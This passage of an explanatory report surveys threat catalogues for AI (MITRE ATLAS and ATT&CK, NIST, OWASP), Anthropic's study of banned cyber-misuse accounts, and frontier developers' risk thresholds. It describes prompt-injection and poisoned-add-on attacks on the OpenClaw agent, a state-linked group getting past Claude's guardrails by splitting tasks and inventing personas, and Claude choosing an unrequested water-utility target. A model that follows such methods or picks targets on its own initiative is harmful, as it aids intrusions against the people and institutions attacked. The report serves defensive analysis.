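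MITRE published its report on 9 February, six days after the last of these. Its analysts matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques and combined them in a single graph, which shows the techniques that different attack routes share. Prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were among the most common techniques. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the shared techniques "chokepoint techniques". Defending against them is a good use of money because one defence should protect against several attacks.

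Attackers don't always need a common technique, however. Whoever sent the malicious link could change OpenClaw's settings through the user's browser without tricking the model. Attackers could also read credentials on the exposed control panels without a prompt. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have left both openings. A defence against changes to the agent's configuration was an obvious one to add, but MITRE's table of mitigations described it as "Still Under Investigation".

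The sample was also small and unusual, with four incidents that all involved one product. MITRE's report calls them "critical incidents", but ATLAS classes them all as exercises. According to the report, the poisoned add-on had more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, while the ATLAS case study records 16 people who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger number was apparently part of the demonstration, since the researcher had exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the add-on look trustworthy.

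Real attackers have used one of these routes. MITRE now grades publishing poisoned agent tools as realised, and cites a report of OpenClaw add-ons that stole cryptocurrency. The four demonstrations were therefore a useful early warning, though they show little about how often such attacks happen. OpenClaw's own community has since used the catalogue in a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which examines the agent, its connections to chat apps and the add-on registry.

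### ATLAS and frontier developers

In 2023, Ee and colleagues thought ATLAS was a solid start but better suited to security specialists than to people who build models. They asked for tactics that reflect how AI systems work, such as "compromising training pipelines". They also wanted more detail on methods that enable misuse, especially ways to bypass a model's guardrails.

MITRE has instead added four tactics since that report, all from ATT&CK: privilege escalation, credential access, command and control, and lateral movement. There is a good case for adding them. Agents have passwords and permissions and run on computers, so attacks on them have come to look more like ordinary intrusions, and security teams already know the vocabulary.

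Grouping techniques by tactic is less useful to machine-learning engineers. An engineer who wants to know how somebody could tamper with a training run has to search several tactics. For instance, corrupting the training data can come under persistence, while a compromised supplier comes under initial access. MITRE labels every defence with the phases of development in which it applies, such as data preparation or deployment. If it labelled techniques the same way, engineers could find what they need without any change to the tactics.

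Guardrail bypass has received some of the attention that Ee and colleagues wanted. Storm-2139 is a real case of it, and MITRE has written long entries on guardrails and on training models to behave safely. But none of the 35 newer techniques is mainly a way to get past a model's refusal to help with something dangerous. The closest one delays an instruction until a later message, and MITRE's example of it involves getting past a control on an agent's tools. The catalogue therefore has little on this point for a developer worried about biological weapons.

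Coverage of the training pipeline is better but uneven. ATLAS now has separate entries for poisoned datasets, models and agent tools, and its description of lateral movement includes training pipelines as a target. These entries are most useful to a company that downloads other people's models and data. A frontier developer also faces the risk of an insider altering its training run, which none of the two dozen newest case studies describes.

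Anthropic, a frontier developer, recently reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts to send its Claude models 16 million queries, and had trained their own models on the answers. This averages fewer than 700 queries per account, so a limit on each account might not have caught the extraction. MITRE's advice on query limits includes watching for requests that an attacker has spread across many accounts.

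### NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists

Other catalogues cover many of the same attacks but sort them differently. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies them by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists four goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and enabling misuse. Guardrail bypass fits more clearly under the last of these than under any of the tactics in ATLAS.

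OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models runs from prompt injection to "unbounded consumption", which is use that exhausts computing power or leads to huge bills. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. It writes for people who build applications, so its lists include weaknesses that can cause harm without an attacker, such as giving a model more permissions than it needs.

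Context poisoning shows how the schemes differ:

| Catalogue | Where context poisoning fits | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique for persistence | Tracing an attack step by step and finding evidence that it works |
| NIST's taxonomy | Usually indirect prompt injection against a deployed system, by an attacker who controls something the model reads | Stating exactly what a defence or test assumes about the attacker |
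| OWASP's list for language models | Mostly under prompt injection | A first review of a chatbot or similar application |
| OWASP's list for agents | An entry of its own, memory and context poisoning | A first review of an agent |

CyberDefenders recommends ATLAS for techniques and cases, and the other two for vocabulary and the framing of risks. NIST's taxonomy is more useful than this suggests, because its categories require testers to state what access they assume an attacker has, which ATLAS technique names do not. Suppose a developer reports that a filter stops 99% of attempts to get past a model's guardrails. If the testers could only send queries, the result is little evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who has stolen the weights and can design attacks against a private copy.

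OWASP's lists are the quickest to use, so a small team with a week before launch should probably start there. But a list of ten headings can't show how one weakness leads to another, so a company facing a determined adversary will soon need ATLAS as well.

### Systems with several agents

Companies increasingly have agents hand work to one another, and the catalogues are weakest here. Zenity lists interactions between agents among the monitoring blind spots that ATLAS helps companies find. OWASP's list for agents has separate entries for insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

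ATLAS covers parts of this. Radware's researchers showed that a compromised assistant could email the same hidden instructions to its user's contacts, whose assistants might then follow them. MITRE also warns that changing a shared configuration affects every agent that uses it, and advises limiting how many times agents can pass a task along. However, none of the 35 newer techniques deals specifically with one agent impersonating another, with tampering in the messages between agents, or with agents working together against their operator. Zenity's point is therefore only partly right, because an analyst who goes through ATLAS technique by technique will mostly consider one agent at a time.

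The number of channels between agents, which the catalogues do not yet cover, grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of ten agents can send messages to all the others, there are 10 × 9 = 90 one-way channels that an attacker might use. If nine of them can communicate only through the tenth, there are 18, but an attacker who takes over the tenth controls all the traffic. Until the catalogues cover these channels, an analyst can apply ATLAS to each agent and then examine each channel, asking what the receiving agent would do if the message were false. Cascading failures often happen without an attacker, so the hazard analysis that engineers use for accidents is a better way to look for them.

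## Cataloguing attacks that use AI models

ATLAS mostly records attacks on AI systems, but developers also need to know how people use models to attack others. ATT&CK already covered most of the steps in a network intrusion, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a company still has to find a way in, stay hidden and copy the data. Defenders lacked a record of which steps attackers give to the AI.

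Few organisations can compile a catalogue of attacks that use AI models. The victim of an intrusion may find a malicious program but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The company that runs the model can see the request but often doesn't learn what happened afterwards. The most detailed public record so far probably comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

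*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The paper excludes other accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned in the same period because there was too little detail about their malicious activity to map it onto ATT&CK.

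For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures it described, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK. If a user had asked for a program that steals saved passwords and then for help hiding it from antivirus software, the summary would mention both requests, and the account would get at least two entries. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Anthropic published the results as an interactive chart, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

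The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. These were some of the most common uses, with one rare use for comparison:

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) | 6.5% |

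About ten accounts used Claude to develop malware for every one that used it for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare, and much less to make decisions once they are inside a network. That describes these accounts fairly, but it doesn't show that Claude is less useful in the later stages, because many attackers never get into a network and so have no chance to ask for help there. The malware figure also includes people who sought help with malicious code that didn't work or that nobody used.

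The choice of accounts also affects the percentages. Someone who asked a single precise question would probably leave too little evidence to map, so the sample is likely to favour heavy users. It also contains only people whom Anthropic caught. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) describes most AI-enabled attacks as noisy but reports that some Chinese hackers work slowly to avoid detection. If they are as careful with their AI accounts as in their victims' networks, the sample will tend to miss them. It will also miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because no AI company can monitor that use.

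### A score for ranking accounts

Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserved the most attention, so Guru and colleagues gave each one a score from 0 to 100. The AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) is the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | The user's intent and technical sophistication, efforts to avoid detection, and signals from threat intelligence |
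| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the help available from the model, not to a weakness in the victim's system.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add them, and they give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose an analyst gives this user 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The two rules then give:

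- adding: 0 + 30 + 20 = 50
- multiplying: 0 × 30 × 20 = 0

Multiplying the scores suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack needs every factor and nobody in this example intends one. Adding them is better for choosing which cases a safety team should review. The model has still produced something dangerous, and the team will want to know before a malicious user makes the same request. Adding also helps when an attacker has built working malware but investigators know of no victim. Multiplying would reduce that case's total to zero because its impact score is zero, and the team could miss it while there was still time to act.

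Multiplication can account for somewhat more of the risk than this example suggests. The threat is zero in the example because only the user's intentions are scored. If the exploit might leak to somebody who would use it, the threat is greater than zero, and an analyst estimating the probability of harm should include that possibility.

Addition also has a drawback, because very different accounts can end up with the same total. A determined criminal who got little from the model and harmed nobody might score 35 + 15 + 0 = 50, the same as the careless beginner. An account with half marks on each component would also score 50. Under multiplication, that account would get only an eighth of the maximum, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean half the danger of a score of 100. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict success, and anyone who uses them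 should look at the three components as well as the total.

Another difficulty is that Claude grades the users' technical sophistication from their prompts and tool use. A beginner with a capable agent can leave a record full of expert commands, and Claude might credit the beginner with the agent's skill. Guru and colleagues checked how much this component mattered by removing it and ranking the accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean they were identical. Grading errors therefore can't have changed the ranking much. The check doesn't cover the other components, some of which depend on Anthropic's own classifiers.

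Another of the study's findings depends more on the grades. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that skill is a poor guide to how much an attacker gains from AI. They may be right, but random errors in Claude's grades would also lower the correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger.

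### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are moving from preparing attacks to working inside their victims' networks, without having to become more skilled.

The help that attackers asked for did change in that direction. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts to exploit, rose by 8.9%, and those of automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development, which includes malware, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. But these changes are small compared with the jump in the risk figures. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Perhaps many accounts were just below the threshold between low and medium risk, so a small increase in their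 scores moved many of them above it. The average score for each half of the year would be a better measure than the share of accounts above a threshold.

Better detection could also raise the share of riskier accounts in Anthropic's sample, even if attackers' behaviour did not change. Suppose that in each half of the year there were 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 riskier ones. If Anthropic caught a fifth of each group in the first half, its sample would contain 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so 33% would be riskier. If in the second half it caught half of the riskier group and still a fifth of the low-risk group, the sample would contain 250 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, and the riskier share would rise to 56%.

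These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's detection may have improved much less than that. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but don't estimate how much. New classifiers could also have affected the result because the score uses their output.

Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. A set of banned accounts can't establish this, because its size depends on how hard the company looks and which cases it keeps. Other evidence suggests that attackers are becoming more ambitious with AI. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) describes state-linked and criminal hackers who use automation and agents to find new victims and get past traditional defences. The trend in Anthropic's data is therefore believable, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of its size.

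### GTG-1002

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the highest score in the study, 100. According to MITRE, it was probably a Chinese espionage group, and in September 2025 it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators got past Claude's guardrails by breaking the attack into small tasks and inventing personas for themselves. Anthropic reported the campaign that November.

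The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, so Claude could run them itself instead of suggesting commands for a person to type. The operators set the strategy. Claude mapped the targets' internet-facing services, broke in through a flaw in a public server, searched the internal network, and collected credentials that gave it access to more systems. It adapted when it found unexpected systems, and it prepared tens of thousands of stolen records for removal. Claude summarized the data it had collected, and the operators reviewed the summary before approving the transfer.

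GTG-1002 did this without using an unusual number of techniques. It used 30, across 13 tactics. That is well above the median of 16 techniques, but Guru and colleagues found dozens of medium-risk accounts with comparable profiles and several low-risk accounts that used more than 30. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques correlated with the risk score at only 0.27.

Their main lesson is that GTG-1002 was dangerous because an agent chained the steps together, and that counting the techniques an attacker used doesn't show this. Two attackers might both scan a target, break in, search the network, steal credentials and move to another machine. One asks Claude for help with each step, runs the code by hand and comes back when something fails. The other gives an agent the target and lets it do all five steps. A table of techniques would look the same for both. But if the first attacker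 needs an hour between steps to read the results and decide what to do, the four pauses add up to 120 hours over 30 targets. The second attacker can run 30 agents at once without these pauses.

The speed also undermines the kill chain method, which relies on defenders improving their defences between attempts. If an agent tries again within minutes, defenders have no time to do this unless they also automate their response.

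The description of the campaign, in which Claude made decisions that a human operator would normally have to make, is persuasive evidence for the lesson, though it is only one example. The score of 100 is weaker evidence. An account needs full marks on every component to get 100, but a state-linked group that broke into government systems would score highly for threat and impact even if people had typed every command. Using agentic tools adds points for vulnerability, but 80% of the accounts in the study used Claude Code, so those points barely distinguish GTG-1002 from the others.

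Guru and colleagues found that one type of activity, lateral movement, tended to go with a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The link may be partly circular, because anyone assessing an account's impact would naturally treat work inside a victim's network as more serious. Guru and colleagues expect the marker to lose its value as more attackers use AI for lateral movement.

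The method could record only behaviour that already had a label in ATT&CK, so all 13,873 observations fitted a category. Guru and colleagues name several kinds of behaviour that had no label, including orchestrating an entire attack, selecting targets autonomously, and executing without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and were discussing this with MITRE when they published the study.

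### AI in ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

MITRE had already begun to add more on AI. It released version 19 on 28 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic published its study.

ATT&CK already included a sub-technique for obtaining access to AI tools, and version 19 added two techniques for using them, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. "Query public AI services" covers asking a model to gather and analyse public information, such as who works at a company and what technology it uses. "Generate content" covers producing material such as phishing messages, forged documents and cloned voices.

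The entry for generated content also includes material that people write themselves or buy from others. This makes sense for a catalogue of behaviour, since a forged letter does the same damage whether a person or an AI model wrote it. But readers cannot tell from the number of attackers recorded under the technique how many used AI.

These entries offer defenders few countermeasures. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) explains that ordinary company defences can't easily prevent the activity because it happens outside the company's systems, and that much of it is invisible to the target. MITRE advises defenders to watch for later steps, such as the arrival of a phishing message. The AI developer usually holds the log that would reveal the activity itself.

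The sub-technique for obtaining AI tools has the same problem, and the evidence MITRE lists under it is uneven. Two of its five examples relate to destructive attacks in Poland in 2025. Investigators believe a language model wrote one of the programs involved, because the comments in its code made no sense. This is a weak clue, since people write senseless comments too. The evidence is much firmer in another example, in which APT28, a Russian state group, deployed malware that can query a language model for commands to run on an infected machine. The queries happen during the attack, so a defender may be able to spot the traffic to the AI service.

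A small difference in technique counts between two campaigns may reflect who did the counting. MITRE's record of GTG-1002 has 26 rows of techniques and sub-techniques, while Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques. They single out three of the group's hands-on techniques, which involve logging in to remote machines, exploiting internal services and packaging stolen data. None of the three has a row in MITRE's table, although MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement. MITRE warns that its campaign entries contain only the techniques available in public reports, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake.

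In that record, 23 of the 26 rows mention Claude's role, but only in their written descriptions. Analysts can filter ATT&CK campaigns by technique, but not by whether an agent chose the next step.

Version 20 followed in October. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and "anti-automation evasion" as new. ATLAS already covered prompt injection, which is an attack on a model. Adding it to ATT&CK should help security teams that know the older catalogue and now have agents on their networks. The new techniques still describe individual actions, so they don't record how an agent links one action to the next. The number of tactics stayed at 15, so MITRE has not made orchestration a tactic of its own.

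Orchestration does not fit well as a tactic, because tactics are goals and orchestration is a way of working towards any goal. It would probably fit better as a label on a whole campaign, with a note of who or what chose each step and how many steps ran without human approval. MITRE already has a format that could hold this label. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* includes a chapter on Attack Flow, which records how attackers combine techniques in sequence. Filling in the label would be harder, because rapid commands in a victim's logs could also come from an ordinary script. Investigators would usually need the AI developer's records or the attacker's own files to tell the difference.

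### The Mexican government breach

Investigators did recover such files from a campaign that MITRE added in version 20. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises the findings of the security company Gambit. A single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The AI helped with reconnaissance, exploits, running commands and analysing data.

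The attacker took 195 million citizen records, or 150 gigabytes of data, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026). That is more than Mexico's population, so some people must have more than one record. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and a city's water utility as victims, while ThreatCluster reports that the Mexican authorities denied any confirmed breach. The recovered material makes a complete denial hard to accept, but the exact scale of the breach remains uncertain.

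Dragos, an industrial security company, studied the attack on the water utility. Without being asked about industrial systems, Claude identified that the utility's office network was close to its operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It singled out a management interface as a valuable target and helped develop a way to reach it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control systems. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems at a Mexican water utility* adds that the AI created no new industrial attack techniques.

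The attack on the utility used unremarkable techniques. More worryingly, Claude picked out a target the attacker had not asked about, which is close to the autonomous target selection that Guru and colleagues found missing from ATT&CK. This could lead an ordinary data thief to a water system they would otherwise have overlooked. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same broad pattern in research from around the time of the Black Hat security conference in August, with AI making attacks faster and larger without replacing the methods behind them. Existing catalogues are still useful because defences against the familiar methods still apply.

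The breach also shows that data from a single company can miss part of an attack. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish. Anthropic's logs would therefore cover mostly the intrusion, and OpenAI's mostly the data analysis. If other attackers divide their work this way, the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study will be an incomplete record of what even the people Anthropic caught were doing.

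More than one attacker fits this pattern. Trend Micro has identified two groups, one working in Spanish and the other in Portuguese, that used AI agents to break into government and financial organisations in several Latin American countries. The groups share tools and tactics but appear to be separate.

Catalogues built on public reports record such attacks late. Gambit delayed publishing its full report until 10 April 2026 to give the victims time to respond, and ATT&CK added the breach six months later. A developer that relied on ATT&CK alone would have learned of the campaign about eight months after it ended.

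### Fraud and influence operations

Much of the harm people do with AI involves no intrusion. A fraudster can persuade a victim to send money, and a propagandist can post false stories from accounts they opened normally. ATT&CK now covers the creation of deceptive content, but it still mainly deals with what attackers do to computer systems.

MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3) catalogues tactics and techniques drawn from the behaviour of fraudsters. Another MITRE framework, AADAPT, covers threats to cryptocurrency. The nearest equivalent for influence operations is DISARM, an open framework that sorts disinformation campaigns into tactics and techniques, from planning to measuring the results. It includes the use of AI to produce false text, images, audio and video.

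The same AI output, such as a clone of a public figure's voice, can belong in all of these catalogues. If an attacker uses the voice to ring an employee and ask for a password, ATT&CK covers the deception and the intrusion that follows. If the attacker asks a pensioner for a bank transfer, F3 is the better guide because the important steps include moving the money out of reach. If the attacker releases a fake recording the week before an election, DISARM helps analysts work out how the attacker plans to spread it and to whom. An AI developer may see only the request for the voice, so its analysts need to consider all three possibilities.

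These catalogues all depend on a supply of real cases, which is why none of them offers much help with biological weapons.

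## Writing threat scenarios for harms that have no record

A developer that wants to prevent an AI-enabled catastrophe has no past cases to study. Other dangerous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can do the same. A biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system might be irreversible, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Models can also gain dangerous abilities quickly, perhaps before anyone has built safeguards against them.

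Even a complete catalogue of past attacks would record only what attackers could do with the tools they had. A step that has always been too difficult for criminals will rarely appear in ATT&CK, but a new model might make it possible. Analysts therefore write threat scenarios for attacks that nobody has carried out yet.

### From an outcome to a test

On 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which includes advice on writing such scenarios for cyberattacks. The paper draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies. The table arranges its main recommendations as a procedure and applies them to an invented example.

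| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | What is the harm, and how large is it? | All the hospitals in a region lose their computer systems for two weeks |
| 2. Actor | Who would do it, and with what skills and money? | Five extortionists who can run other people's tools but can't write their own |
| 3. Steps | What would they have to do? | Get in, spread through the network, disable the backups, lock the systems, demand payment |
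| 4. AI help | Which steps are too hard for them without AI? | Spreading through an unfamiliar network and finding the backups |
| 5. Assumptions | What has to be true for this to work? | The hospitals follow good security practice, the group has three months and no expert to ask, and the model's safeguards fail |
| 6. Threshold | What ability in a model would change the outcome? | It can guide such a group from a first foothold to the backups of a well-run network |
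| 7. Test | How would the developer detect that ability? | People with similar skills attempt the task on a practice network, some with the model and some without |

For the first step, the Forum suggests consulting experts and studying the worst attacks on record, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017. The scenario needs to specify how large the outcome is. "Disruption to healthcare" is too vague to help anyone decide how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous, because it could mean one clinic losing its booking system for an afternoon.

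The fourth step is to find the bottlenecks, the tasks that most limit the actor. AI help with anything else makes little difference. The extortionists in this example can buy malware, so a model that refused to write it would barely slow them down. They would get much more help from a model that could explain an unfamiliar network to them.

The bottleneck depends on the assumptions, so the Forum wants companies to state them. If the group recruits a former network administrator, spreading through the network may no longer be the hard part. If the hospitals are years behind on security updates, a much weaker model might be enough. Readers can then check whether the stated assumptions still hold, and a company can write a second scenario for cases where they don't.

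Crossing the threshold should have a consequence. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. In the hospital example, the developer might promise that if people with the model reach the backups more often than people without it by a stated margin, the safeguards will block a stated share of such requests. If the safeguards can't do that, the developer should pause development or deployment until they can. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include a safety margin, because a model's abilities may jump between tests.

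A trial on a practice network is slow and expensive. The Forum suggests that companies also link their scenarios to existing benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A company can run such a benchmark on every new model. But fixing a bug is very different from finding a way through a hospital network, so a good use of the score is to decide when to run the trial.

### Starting from a capability or from an outcome

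Companies can also begin at the sixth step. They name an ability that seems dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and test for it without first working out who would use it and for what. Thresholds based on such abilities, called capability thresholds, are the most common kind in companies' frameworks for cyber risk, according to the Forum. Outcome thresholds start from a defined scenario and are based on how much the model contributes to it. Companies could also base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk itself, which is what they care about but is very hard to estimate.

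These are shortened versions of the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from four of its members:

| Company | Type, according to the Forum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
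| Meta | Outcome | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from fraud and scams |
| OpenAI | Capability | High: the model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

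The two types overlap despite their different labels. Meta's first outcome and OpenAI's "High" capability both describe a model that can break into a well-defended organisation from start to finish, and a tester could use much the same practice network for both. Google DeepMind's threshold is labelled a "capability" threshold but depends on expected harm, so applying it requires a scenario.

Meta's third outcome, large-scale fraud, shows the advantage of starting from harm. Such fraud requires no remarkable technical ability, so a company that listed frightening capabilities could easily leave it out, and the other three companies' thresholds don't mention it. Starting from a capability also has an advantage, because an ability to find unknown flaws is dangerous in many scenarios, including some nobody has written. A developer should probably use both approaches, writing scenarios to find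 out which abilities matter and then testing for those abilities in a general form.

Most of the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, and suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first. The espionage group GTG-1002 is a strong counterexample, because Claude mostly helped it attack many organisations with little effort. A threshold based only on whether a beginner can now do an expert's work would miss this gain. OpenAI's "High" threshold comes closer to capturing it because it covers models that remove bottlenecks to working at scale.

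The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significantly" also leave a lot to the company's judgement, and that companies have yet to decide how to count small amounts of help to many people. A model that slightly improved the chances of success for each of 10,000 amateur hackers might do more damage than one that greatly improved them for a single gang.

### Thresholds in use in 2026

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181* that OpenAI classified its model Astra as Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold, in August 2026, and that Astra was still on track for a wide release. A threshold of this kind commits the company to stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid a release, so the public needs to know what those safeguards are and whether they work.

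Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February and lists version 3.3 as effective from 26 May. Critics object that the third version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. That may be so, but without the promise, a threshold gives outsiders much less idea of what will happen when a model crosses it.

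The company's risk reports explain its scenarios in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is organised around three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but still finds the omission odd. The omission is a natural result of starting from outcomes, because a company that considers only the worst ones will leave out smaller but more likely harms.

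Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be difficult even with good access to the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true if the threshold has a safety margin. The disagreement still matters because an early warning is useful only if people act on it.

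### The EU Code of Practice

Laws now cover some of this work. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them.

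The Code's July 2025 safety and security chapter requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then use the scenarios when they model how each risk could lead to harm. Signatories decide how many scenarios to write and how much detail to include, so two companies could comply while doing very different amounts of work.

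Signatories must also set a security goal that names the threat actors their defences should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other actors the company expects. Intelligence services fall under the last category, so a company has some room to decide that it doesn't expect them. For a more exact goal, a company can use the classes of attacker defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

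### A biological scenario by stage

Biological weapons are the usual example of a harm too dangerous to learn about from experience. An analyst can divide a biological attack into five broad stages and ask what a developer could test at each stage without using dangerous material.

| Stage | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Would the model help someone who had revealed a wish to kill many people? | Check that the model refuses and that monitoring alerts the company's staff |
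| Planning | Could a person without training produce a workable plan? | Ask experts to grade novices' plans for a harmless project, made with and without the model |
| Acquisition | Would suppliers' checks stop this person? | Check that the model refuses to help anyone get round them |
| Production | Could this person do the practical work? | Compare how often novices complete harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model |
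| Release | Could this person cause harm on the intended scale? | Rely mostly on expert judgement |

A developer can turn a stage of the scenario, such as production, into a test. If the scenario assumes that the actor has a science degree but little laboratory experience, the developer recruits people with that background and chooses a harmless task that requires similar general skills. A randomly chosen group uses the model with its safeguards switched off, while the other group uses ordinary reference material and the internet. The difference in how many people finish the task is an estimate of the model's uplift, meaning the help it provides beyond what was already available. The threshold is a difference large enough to worry the experts who wrote the scenario.

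The volunteers in such a trial may give up sooner than a determined attacker, and success at the harmless task may not carry over to the dangerous one. The trial also covers only one stage, so analysts have to interpret the results within the full scenario. If acquisition would stop the actor anyway, a large improvement in production adds little risk, and if several stages become slightly easier at once, no single test may show cause for concern.

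In August, Anthropic updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz reads the new version as covering only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. This narrower threshold is easier to test and makes sense if expertise is what attackers lack. It would fail if an attacker had the expertise but lacked something else, so Anthropic needs at least one scenario in which the actor is a trained scientist.

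The first stage is no longer entirely hypothetical. In his exchange with critics, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in biological uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Blocked attempts give the company some evidence about who tries and what they ask for, but not about how far they would have got.

The choice of actor also affects where a company looks for gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A scenario about a member of the public would not have exposed this problem, but one about a contractor would have led somebody to ask whether the filters covered contractors.

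### The AI system as the adversary

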